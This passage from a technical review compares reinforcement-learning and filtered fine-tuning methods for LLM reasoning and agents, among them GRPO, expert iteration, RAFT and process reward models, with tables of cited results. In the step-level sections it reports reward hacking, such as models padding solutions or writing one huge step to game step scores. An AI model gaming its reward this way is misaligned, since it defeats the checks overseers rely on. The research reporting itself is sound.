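Of the three comparisons, only the one on curated prompts was registered, and GRPO had 19,200 rollouts in it, while RFT had 14,016. Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results, but both methods had the same number of rollouts in those. GRPO's lead is about as large in all three, so the extra rollouts probably don't explain it.

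Three rounds of expert iteration on the curated prompts reached 70.1%. The improvement equals 27% of GRPO's gain over the base model, or about 30% of the gap between RFT and GRPO.

GRPO's models wrote longer answers and hit the token limit more often, which counted as a failure. Even if every RFT answer that hit the limit were counted as right and every such GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the test problems. On the longer problems, between 26% and 48% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, so those scores are not very informative. In an exploratory check, doubling the limit raised GRPO's lead on curated prompts to 15.0 points on the test problems and 11.5 on the longer ones.

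Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. On the easy problems, the base model already scored 92.0%, and no trained model scored above 97%.

RFT probably failed on hard problems because it trained mostly on problems that the model could already solve. The 34 hard prompts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions, about 7%. A lack of correct solutions to copy was not the cause, since the base model found at least one right answer for 95 of the 100 mixed prompts in 192 attempts per prompt. Under GRPO, by contrast, a prompt stops affecting the model once every attempt at it succeeds. On the mixed prompts, the proportion of groups of attempts with identical rewards rose from 26–29% in the first 25 updates to 61–70% in the last 25.

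Chaudhry had predicted that much of GRPO's advantage came from this automatic choice of prompts, and that RFT trained on the curated set would recover most of the 8.2 points between RFT on mixed prompts and GRPO on curated ones. Instead, RFT's score fell by 2.7 points. The fall may not be an effect of curation, since it is close to the variation between machines and the two RFT arms used different learning rates, but the predicted gain did not appear. Curation changed GRPO's score by one point.

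However, this did not test balanced data, because curation removed 20 of the 34 hard prompts but only 7 of the 33 easy ones, and RFT still kept every correct solution. Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of solutions per prompt might narrow the gap, but did not try it.

Two control runs used GRPO with rewards that did not depend on correctness. A random reward lowered the model's score to 47.7%, and a format-only reward, given for any explicit final answer, also left it below the base model. GRPO's gain in greedy accuracy therefore depended on rewarding correct answers.

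RFT raised sampled accuracy from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4% after one round, and to 58.5% after three, but the format-only control reached 60.3%. RFT may therefore have taught the model little more than how to finish an answer. On GSM8K, which none of the models trained on, the base model scored 88.0%, the format-only control 93.2% and the GRPO models 92.7% to 93.3%. A gain on GSM8K can thus come entirely from formatting, which matters when interpreting the studies that report parity.

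These results all come from one family of synthetic problems and one small model, which Chaudhry trained using LoRA, a technique that updates only a small set of added parameters. Expert iteration refreshed its samples three times, compared with 300 times for GRPO, and was not tuned separately.

### Sampling continually

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested RAFT, a filtered-sampling method that refreshes its samples as often as GRPO does. In each iteration, the model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems and was trained to make the correct ones more likely, and the updated model then wrote the next set. The problems came from a pool of about 860,000, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions.

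Within each iteration, the samples become slightly stale as the model changes. A variant called RAFT++ corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. It caps this ratio to prevent very large updates.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, averaged 23.6% on three mathematics tests before further training. Training it with RAFT raised the average to 52.3%, compared with 56.1% for RAFT++ and 56.3% for GRPO. PPO, an older outcome RL algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward, reached 52.5%. Xiong and colleagues tuned all the methods, so poor tuning of GRPO is a less likely explanation for the small gap between GRPO and RAFT++.

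RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown coincided with a steep fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same solution every time, so filtering has few new solutions to choose from. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the upper cap in RAFT++, entropy fell less and the later results improved. The near-tie therefore applies to training runs of this length, and GRPO's lead might grow in longer ones.

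*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO is a form of filtered SFT. In the usual set-up, the reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, and every token in the attempt receives the same credit. According to the paper, GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward then amounts to SFT on correct attempts and the reverse of SFT on wrong ones, plus a rule for how strongly to weight each group.

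To test whether GRPO's weighting rule matters, a simplified method replaced it with equal weights. In the mask example, each of the two right answers would get +1 instead of +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones −1 instead of −0.58. On GSM8K, the simplified method scored 91.5% with Qwen3-8B, against 92.1% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it scored 83.7%, against 82.4% for GRPO.

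These results suggest that GRPO's exact weights are unimportant on GSM8K. They do not show that imitation is enough, because the simplified method still trains on failures, which ordinary SFT never does. The arm that trained only on successes is a better test of imitation, and it did less well. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53.6% when trained on successes alone, 65.9% with failures included and 71.4% with GRPO. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, training on successes alone scored higher than GRPO, at 44.0% against 37.7%. Samineni and colleagues report one score per condition and no spread across seeds, so the difference for either model could be due to variation between seeds.

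Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, also included an arm that trained only on successes, using the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions. The table collects the arms that resemble expert iteration, all without negative examples:

| Study and test | Training problems | New samples | Base | Successes only | GRPO | Share recovered |
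|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, mixed prompts | 100 | once | 67.3% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 20% |
| Chaudhry, curated prompts | 73 | three rounds | 67.3% | 70.1% | 77.8% | 27% |
| Samineni and colleagues, Countdown, 1.5B | 8,000 | continually | 0.1% | 53.6% | 71.4% | 75% |
| Samineni and colleagues, GSM8K, 1.5B | 7,500 | continually | 22.7% | 75.0% | 78.2% | 94% |
| Zhu and colleagues, MATH, 7B | 7,500 | continually | 63.2% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 83% |
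| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT, 7B | 860,000 | continually | 23.6% | 52.3% | 56.3% | 88% |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++, 7B | 860,000 | continually | 23.6% | 56.1% | 56.3% | 99% |

Refreshing the samples is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference. An SFT step on fresh successes follows the policy gradient, and RAFT stays close to that condition because it makes few updates before sampling again. On the mixed prompts, Chaudhry's RFT made 1,992 updates from a single set of samples. The improvement from one round to three is consistent with this explanation, but it is small, and the three-round arm also made more updates.

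The number of problems also differs. Chaudhry's RFT trained the model several times on solutions to at most 100 problems, so the model could learn those solutions without learning much that transfers. GRPO reused the same few prompts but trained on new attempts each time.

The dominance of easy problems explains less than it seems to, because RAFT also keeps every correct solution and so overrepresents easy problems too. But RAFT samples frequently, so a problem contributes more as the model gets better at it, whereas hard problems stay at 7% of the data when it is sampled only once.

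Scoring accounts for some of the rest. Samineni and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 0.07% for the DeepSeek model before their training, although its developers had already tuned it for mathematics. The model almost certainly failed on the answer format, so any method that teaches the format would recover most of the gain.

A milder version of this problem affects the 7-billion-parameter results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 41.3% on a 500-problem version of MATH in Xiong and colleagues' evaluation, which sampled with more randomness, and 63.2% on the MATH test set in Zhu and colleagues'. Using the higher figure as the base would lower RAFT's share of the gain on the 500-problem version from 90% to roughly 78%. Chaudhry's three-round arm recovers 47% of GRPO's gain in sampled accuracy, which also narrows the gap between the studies but does not close it.

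Continual sampling is therefore the best-supported explanation, though the number of problems is a strong alternative. Chaudhry's two arms on curated prompts used the same problems and the same number of rollouts (14,016), and differed only in whether sampling took one round or three. Comparing a single draw with continual sampling under the same conditions would distinguish between the two explanations.

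### When expert iteration beat PPO

In 2024 the ranking was often the reverse. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared expert iteration with PPO using Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of word problems. The scores below are for one greedy attempt, with the smaller model first:

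| Test and starting point | Before | Expert iteration | PPO, final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after SFT | 41%, 48% | 48%, 53% | 44%, 51% |
| GSM8K, no SFT | 5%, 3% | 31%, 40% | 32%, 41% |
| SVAMP, no SFT | 6%, 5% | 58%, 69% | 44%, 51% |

Expert iteration used far more samples than PPO. It made 96 attempts per problem in each round, while PPO, when started from an SFT model, reached its best GSM8K score with about 60,000 rollouts in total. PPO still took about as long, roughly a day, because its memory needs slowed sampling. In the runs without SFT, Havrilla and colleagues also tried expert iteration with four attempts per problem. It then needed about as many samples as PPO on GSM8K and scored a few points lower than with 96 attempts.

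They suggest that neither method explored much beyond what the pretrained model could already do, which would leave little for PPO's extra machinery to add. PPO also collapsed after a hundred or so updates without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it needed a carefully separated value network. A share of gain recovered above 100%, as expert iteration has on SVAMP, may therefore be due more to the RL arm than to filtering.

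Havrilla and colleagues sampled from the latest model but restarted fine-tuning from the pretrained model in every round, which they found crucial for the best performance. ReST-EM, a self-training method that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2023, also repeatedly samples and filters solutions, then fine-tunes from the original base model each time. Chaudhry's expert iteration instead continued from the previous round's model. Restarting might have improved its 70.1%, although RAFT did well without restarting.

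### Learning from failures alone

The policy-gradient calculation with unlimited fresh samples implies that failures add nothing in expectation. If so, training on successes alone should do as well as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues tested one arm that only raised the probability of correct attempts and another that only lowered the probability of wrong ones, both using fresh samples from the current model.

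Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.7% on MATH in single attempts when trained only on its failures, compared with 74.1% when trained only on its successes, 76.3% with GRPO and 63.2% for the base model. Training only on failures therefore achieved 95% of GRPO's gain over the base model. On the harder AIME 2025, training only on successes scored highest at 11.6%, followed by GRPO at 10.3% and training only on failures at 10.0%. Training only on successes also made the model's solutions much less varied, which is a disadvantage when a user can sample many attempts.

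The effect on a single token shows how this can work. Suppose the model is about to write its answer to the mask problem and gives probability 0.6 to "6", 0.3 to "12" and 0.1 to "18". It samples "6", which is wrong. Let $\pi_v$ be the probability of token $v$ and $y$ the sampled token. Leaving out a constant factor, the penalty changes the logits (the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities) by

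$$\Delta z_y = -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = \pi_y\pi_v \quad \text{for } v\neq y.$$

The logit of "6" falls by 0.24, while "12" gains 0.18 and "18" gains 0.06. The right answer, "12", gains most because it already had the highest probability among the alternatives. If its probability had been 0.001, it would have gained only 0.0006. Penalising failures thus moves probability towards other answers that were already likely, which helps only if the right answer is among them.

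This would explain why failures-only training succeeds in some experiments and fails in others. In Samineni and colleagues' tests, it brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 76.0% on GSM8K, near GRPO's 78.2%, but left it at 0% on Countdown. A Countdown problem allows so many plausible but wrong expressions that ruling them out one at a time doesn't steer the model toward a correct one.

Xiong and colleagues trained a Llama model with a simple policy-gradient method that gives +1 for success and −1 for failure. Dropping the prompts on which every attempt had failed improved the training reward more than any other single change. The model's other answers to those prompts are probably wrong too. GRPO ignores such prompts automatically, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of its advantage over the simple method to this. Their evidence is not entirely consistent, because subtracting the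 average reward across each prompt's attempts also removes the effect of prompts whose attempts all received the same reward, but that change alone did not help.

Qwen3-4B can answer either directly or after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode to test whether the skill it already had in the long-reasoning mode would transfer. GRPO reached 93.9% on MATH and failures-only training reached 94.0%, close to the long-reasoning mode's 94.5%. Training only on successes brought no improvement, even with continual sampling. The researchers' explanation is that it strengthened the model's dominant way of answering at the expense of a better one that it used less often.

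So failures do contribute something in practice, at least with 4 to 8 attempts per prompt. The best mixture in Zhu and colleagues' experiments kept both successes and failures but gave successes a tenth of the usual weight. It scored 76.6% on MATH, the same as PPO.

### Copying solutions the model did not write

The filtered methods all train on the model's own text. Two experiments from 2026 compared RL with SFT on reference solutions instead, and SFT recovered much less.

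The first experiment concerns abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 2,400 problems that involve finding a missing fact, a hidden rule or the most likely cause. One arm used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The other used SFT on synthetic step-by-step solutions to problems from the same pool, written in the same format. Both arms trained the same kind of added parameters, and the researchers tested the trained models on 11 other tasks, including medical diagnosis and debugging.

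GRPO raised the average score by 5.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while SFT lowered it by 0.4 points for both. Most of the DeepSeek model's gain came from the murder mysteries task, where GRPO raised its score from 26.4% to 56.4%. Without that task, its average gain would be 1.1 points. The Qwen3-4B result is more robust, since GRPO beat SFT on all 11 tasks and the average gain would still be 4.4 points without murder mysteries.

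RL alone was not enough. When Salimi and colleagues ran GRPO on a similar amount of general reasoning data, both models ended slightly below where they started. The SFT result also depends on the quality of the synthetic solutions, so better solutions might have helped more.

In the second experiment, *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch to read a problem as an image and solve it by drawing a series of new images, each adding a step. The researchers then continued training from the same starting model, either with what they call RL or with SFT on reference solutions that were correct and as short as possible.

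At 130 million parameters, RL outperformed SFT on all six tasks. On word problems, GRPO raised accuracy from 23.7% to 84.6%, while SFT raised it to 39.0%, about 25% of GRPO's gain. At 33 million parameters, RL outperformed SFT on four of the six tasks.

On the four tasks that mix text and pictures, "RL" meant repeated RFT, in which the model trained only on its own correct solutions with the fewest images. At 130 million parameters, this also beat training on the optimal reference solutions, by 43.7% to 35.7% on adding up numbers found by tracing curves and by 73.2% to 61.0% on a task that combines arithmetic, counting and painting. These results favour the model's own solutions over the reference ones, but do not show an advantage for GRPO over filtering. RFT also received up to four times as many updates as SFT, and the researchers redrew the model's selected images cleanly before training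 on them.

The shortest solution may also be a poor one for a small model to copy. The optimal solutions to the text problems put up to three operations into each image. On arithmetic expressions, GRPO led the larger model to take smaller steps, raising the number of images per problem from 3.36 to 4.01, which made each step easier to get right. In another of the paper's experiments, SFT alone brought a model of the same size to 78.6% on word problems when the model wrote out its steps image by image. That is far closer to GRPO's 84.6% than to the SFT arm's 39.0%, though the test conditions may differ somewhat. Much of GRPO's lead on word problems may therefore come from finding a step size that suits the model, which better-chosen demonstrations could also teach.

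## Controlled experiments on step-level supervision

GRPO and the filtered-sampling methods reward only the final answer, whereas step-level supervision also scores the steps. The scores can come from people who judge whether each step is sound, or from an estimate of how much the step raised the chance of a right answer. Researchers call both process supervision, but only the first adds human judgment to the training target. With the second, a step can score well because it leads to the right answer, even if a person would not approve of it.

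### Human labels on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues ran the first matched comparison with human step labels, using one 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Annotators labelled 9,856 steps in 1,560 of the model's solutions, and the researchers trained a process reward model (PRM) on these labels. They also trained an outcome reward model (ORM) to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its training required only the known answers and used 96 sampled solutions per problem. Because human labels were scarce, the researchers started the PRM from the ORM's parameters, so the PRM also learned partly from final answers.

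Every arm except plain SFT used expert iteration, and the arms differed in which of its own solutions the model was trained to copy. Final-answer training kept solutions that ended in the right answer. ORM-scored training kept the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions. PRM-scored training treated each step as a separate episode and kept the best of 96 candidate steps. This last method is close to myopic training on human approval, because the selection does not depend on how the solution ends.

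For the table, each model generated 96 solutions per test problem, and a majority vote or a reward model then picked the answer. Reasoning error is the share of correct answers whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. Two people rated 200 correct-answer solutions per model. The low end of each range counts only mistakes that both raters marked, and the high end counts mistakes that either marked.

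| Training | Selection by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| SFT, then final-answer | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| SFT, then final-answer | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| SFT, then ORM-scored | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
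| SFT, then PRM-scored | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |
| Final-answer, no SFT | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Final-answer, no SFT | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| ORM-scored, no SFT | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |

ORM-scored and PRM-scored training had nearly the same error rates. Final-answer error differed by about three of the 1,319 test problems, and reasoning error by less than one solution in 200. The raters disagreed so often that most of the ranges overlap. For the ORM-scored model with SFT, they never both marked a mistake in the same solution.

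Uesato and colleagues compare the 3.8% reasoning error of PRM-scored training with 12.4% for training directly on final answers. The model with the 12.4% error was given no human solutions except five examples in its prompt. A model trained first to imitate human solutions and then on final answers had a reasoning error of 3.7% when the ORM selected its answers. Human step labels therefore explain little of the difference, most of which comes from human demonstrations and the use of a reward model at test time.

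With a single greedy attempt per problem, the SFT model's error was 41.1%. ORM-scored training cut it to 31.2%, PRM-scored training to 34.4%, and final-answer training, which filters samples by their answer, to 35.0%. PRM-scored training achieved 68% of the ORM-scored reduction and did about as well as filtering by answer, though it might have done better with more labels. The researchers chose the best round by its error on the test set, which makes all the expert-iteration arms look better relative to SFT than they are.

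The ORM was not a pure outcome signal, since its predictions agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps but with the final-answer labels it was trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is simpler than working out the answer internally. They also warn that mathematics may be a special case because wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. If an assistant were rewarded for user satisfaction, an outcome model could learn to give manipulation high scores.

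### More labels, and a test of selection

Lightman and colleagues collected far more human feedback. Their labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, and most of these were wrong solutions that the current PRM had rated highly. The team fine-tuned a PRM from GPT-4 on this dataset, PRM800K. Best-of-n selection with this PRM solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. The PRM beat an ORM and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples.

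That comparison was not matched, because the ORM trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled without favouring convincing mistakes. The researchers therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels gave the best selection at every dataset size, followed by a single label from the large PRM for the whole solution, and then a check of the final answer. The large PRM produced both the step labels and the whole-solution labels, so the difference between their results shows the value of knowing where the first mistake is.

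On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the large PRM picked a correct solution from 100 samples 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus, chemistry and physics questions, the ORM did worse than majority voting, while the PRM did better.

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. They tested only selection among samples from one fixed model, where a better scorer helps directly. In RL on mathematics, answers can be checked exactly, so a process reward model has to add something to that check. The researchers also say they do not know how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

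*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that the advantage of step-level supervision in mathematics carries over to other subjects. Its reward models learned step labels only for mathematics, and the labels came from how often continuations of a step succeeded. The process reward model (PRM) beat an outcome reward model (ORM) in best-of-64 selection on 500 MATH problems at every model size, but it had no consistent advantage on graduate-level science questions and programming problems. The 9-billion-parameter PRM won on programming and lost on science, and the 32-billion-parameter PRM did the reverse.

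### Step credit computed from outcomes

Most later work avoids human labels in the same way. It lets a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts the successes. If 6 of 20 continuations reach the right answer, the step's value is 0.3. In symbols, the value of step $a_h$ taken from the partial solution $s_h$ is

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)=\Pr(\text{right final answer}\mid s_h,a_h),$$

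where the policy $\pi$ writes the rest.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the wrong quantity to reward. A poor step taken from a promising position can still have a higher value than a good step from a difficult one. They reward the change in value instead:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)=Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)-Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1},a_{h-1}).$$

The policy $\mu$ that finishes the solutions, called the prover, should differ from the model in training, $\pi$. If they are the same, adding $\alpha A^{\pi}$ to the outcome reward only multiplies the expected update by $1+\alpha$, because progress differs from value by a baseline that does not depend on the current step.

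The prover must also have the right strength. Suppose the base model succeeds 20% of the time after one step and 5% of the time after another, a gap of 15 points. If the prover is the base model with best-of-4 sampling and a perfect selector, it succeeds 59% and 19% of the time, a gap of 40 points. With best-of-100, it succeeds more than 99% of the time after either step, and the gap is under one point. A very strong prover can succeed even after most bad steps, so its success is little evidence that a step was good.

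Setlur and colleagues tested RL with progress rewards on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, starting from RFT. It raised accuracy by 11 and 15 points respectively, over 7 points more than RL with outcome rewards alone, and was about six times as sample-efficient. Training the verifier that predicts progress takes more rollouts in addition to those in the RL run. The 2-billion-parameter SFT model was the best prover for both sizes, so the larger model was probably not just imitating a better one. Earlier attempts at RL with automatically labelled PRMs had gained only 1 to 2% over ORMs.

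Setlur and colleagues say that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer, and their reward allows for that. It assigns credit for the outcome to individual steps. None of these experiments tests whether humans approve of the steps.

PRIME derives step rewards without any continuations. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, train a second language model $\pi_\phi$ during RL, using only right-or-wrong labels on complete solutions. The reward for token $y_t$ in a solution to problem $x$ is

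$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of these rewards predicts whether the solution is correct, and each token's term then serves as its share of the credit. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, PRIME adds this dense credit to the ordinary outcome reward.

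PRIME, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 15.1% higher on average than the SFT model across several reasoning tests. That gain includes the outcome reward's contribution, so it does not isolate the effect of the step rewards. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which describes PRIME's forerunner, gives more direct evidence on step labels. It trained the same kind of reward model on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, and further training on step-level data did not improve the model.

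### When a model exploits the step scores

Cheng, Li and colleagues ran the RL experiment that Lightman and colleagues had left for future work. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 problems, without supervised fine-tuning first. The model averaged 49.3% on five mathematics tests when trained with step scores alone, and 48.3% with answer checking alone. It averaged 53.3% when trained with step scores plus answer checking on a tenth of the problems.

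This is the closest thing to a test of human step judgments inside modern outcome RL, and step scores alone matched answer checking. The advantage of combining the two is less certain. According to *Logs of PURE*, the researchers' training records, the combined method scored 50.9% with answers to all 8,000 problems and 48.3% with answers to only 80. More checked answers should not have lowered the score from 53.3% to 50.9%. Most of that difference comes from one 40-problem test, on which the two models differ by four problems.

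The step-scores-only model also dates from before training broke down through reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score without getting better at the task. How the step scores are combined affects how easily this happens. Suppose a PRM scores the mask solutions from GSM8K as follows, and the flawed one also comes in a version padded with ten harmless restatements that score 0.95 each:

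| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: 0.98, 0.97 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Flawed: 0.98, 0.10 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flawed, with padding | 10.58 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

When step rewards are summed, as is standard in RL, padding makes the flawed solution score more than five times as high as the sound one. *Stop Summation* (2025), the paper on the PURE method, reports that summing made training collapse almost immediately. PURE gives the minimum score to every step up to and including the worst one, and nothing to later steps. Averaging is also common, as *PRPO* (2026) notes, but in this example it still lets padding hide much of the error.

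Even with the minimum, training still produced another exploit. *Logs of PURE* describes a step-level baseline that unintentionally favoured answers with fewer steps, so the model learned to write its whole answer as one extremely long step.

These failures help explain why many developers now use only a checker for mathematics and code. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero without learned reward models because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale RL. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the company's models instead earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A checker also needs little compute, whereas the PRM in *PRPO* occupied eight high-end GPUs. Researchers who keep a learned step reward may give it little weight. In *rePIRL* (2026), it counts 5 to 10% as much as the outcome reward.

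### Turn-level credit for agents

An agent's outcome reward arrives after dozens of tool calls, which leaves more room for step credit to help. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives step credit from the tests that decide success. Suppose a user asks an agent to move an alarm to 06:00 and switch off two others, and three tests check the result. In one attempt, the agent only reads the list of alarms. In another, it changes the time and switches off one of the two alarms but not the other. Both attempts fail, so GRPO gives them the same advantage.

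ProCredit reruns the tests after every turn. If $\Phi_t$ is the fraction that pass after turn $t$, the turn earns

$$r_t=0.5\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}).$$

Each useful change in the alarm task earns a reward of 0.167, while reading the list earns none. Undoing earlier progress reduces the agent's reward. Each turn also receives credit for later progress and final success, so the method is not myopic. As with progress rewards in mathematics, the reward is based entirely on the definition of success, without anyone judging the agent's conduct.

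The table gives the share of tasks completed on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The RL scores average three training runs.

| Qwen3.5 model | Base | SFT | GRPO | Best outcome-only method | ProCredit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17.8% | 19.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| 9B | 19.5% | 31.7% | 72.8% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| 35B | 37.3% | 49.8% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 78.7% |

ProCredit beat GRPO by 4 to 5 points at every model size, but its lead over the best outcome-only method fell from 4.1 points to 0.2 as the models grew. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less often, which leaves less hidden progress to reward. SFT on recorded attempts produced 4%, 23% and 33% of GRPO's gain at the three sizes. On a harder test set with unfamiliar apps, ProCredit again led at every size.

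The timing of the credit mattered. When the researchers added an attempt's final progress to its overall score, without crediting individual turns, the results were not consistently better than GRPO's. This control could also distinguish between failed attempts, so making that distinction does not by itself explain ProCredit's gain. Discounting later rewards by 5% per turn lowered ProCredit's results by 3, 10 and 13 points at the three sizes, putting it below GRPO at the larger two.

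Many tasks have no tests that can run halfway through. For questions that require long web searches, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure progress by how predictable the right answer has become. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript so far. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability it gives to the tokens of the known answer after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The next call earns

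$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

A search that halves the distance scores $\log 2\approx0.69$, and one that finds nothing useful scores about zero. The sum of these terms over a whole attempt depends only on the first and last values, so redundant searches cannot raise it. The full method spreads credit over a few neighbouring turns, which weakens this guarantee, and adds the result to GRPO's outcome advantage.

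On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, TRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 7.2% to 35.6%, while GRPO raised it to 30.0%. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 42.6% with TRACE and 36.4% with GRPO. Across four search benchmarks, TRACE's average lead over GRPO was 4.5 points for the smaller model and 5.6 for the larger. Weighting the turn rewards too heavily reduced the benefit, and spreading credit over too many turns lowered the smaller model's score to 28.9%, slightly below GRPO's. Tao and colleagues ran each of these variants only once.

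Results are more mixed when a model judges each turn. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a language model's score for each turn to the outcome reward. Accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.25 with tool calls and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks that involve operating a computer screen. The evidence is thin because the tool-call test was a single mathematics competition and the screen tasks were also used for training.

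In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) found that the same kind of reward can do harm. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The tasks included choosing, ordering and trimming shots, as well as a longer task called Fine Cut, which covers sound and transitions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and fixed rules scored the finished work. One arm kept the weight of the turn scores fixed, and another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

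| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed turn reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Decaying turn reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

The advantage formula suggests how the fixed reward went wrong. Each turn received GRPO's outcome advantage plus half of its own normalised turn score. The turn score did not account for what followed, including the budget the turn used up. Suppose the agent can either inspect another clip or hand in its edit, and the judge scores another careful inspection higher. Training then makes inspection more likely at that point, and again at the next one. Eventually many attempts run out of budget without handing in an edit. If every attempt at a task fails this way, the outcome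 advantage is zero and only the turn scores drive the update.

The training curves fit this account. After update 30, the turn rewards under the fixed weight kept rising while the outcome scores fell. Inspecting footage was useful early in training, and outcome-only GRPO also taught the model to do more of it. The problem was continuing to reward inspection after the model was already doing enough. ProCredit avoids this particular failure because looking at the same alarms again changes no test result and so receives no reward.

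More detailed feedback was not enough by itself. Zhao and colleagues also tried a form of on-policy distillation in which a frozen copy of the starting model was given extra information and graded every token the student generated. The overall score was 0.277 when the copy was given reference answers and 0.044 when it was given suggestions for each turn.

The decaying schedule worked best, but the researchers chose its timing after seeing when the fixed reward began to fail. Each score averages four evaluations of one trained model, so the scores do not show how much results would vary between training runs. Nearly all of the improvement over outcome-only GRPO came from Fine Cut. The turn judge had rated 36% of the untrained model's turns on that task as harmful, compared with 9 to 12% on the other tasks, so step credit had more room to help. Fine Cut is also the only task whose outcome score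 came entirely from a language model. That model and the turn judge are both Gemini models, so some of the gain may reflect shared biases.

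## Controlled experiments on coding and software engineering

A developer can check a model's programs by running tests on them, just as they can check its mathematics against known answers. Tests are less reliable, because wrong code can pass them. Programming tasks also vary more in length. A contest problem needs one program, while fixing a bug in a large project can take an agent dozens of steps.

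### Single programs

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on about 3,800 problems to write code that is both correct and fast. The supervised arm was RFT with one solution per problem, the fastest correct program among the model's own samples. The two RL arms used GRPO and RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. Failing programs received a reward of 0 or less, while passing programs received between 1 and 2, depending on how few processor instructions they needed compared with the model's other correct programs.

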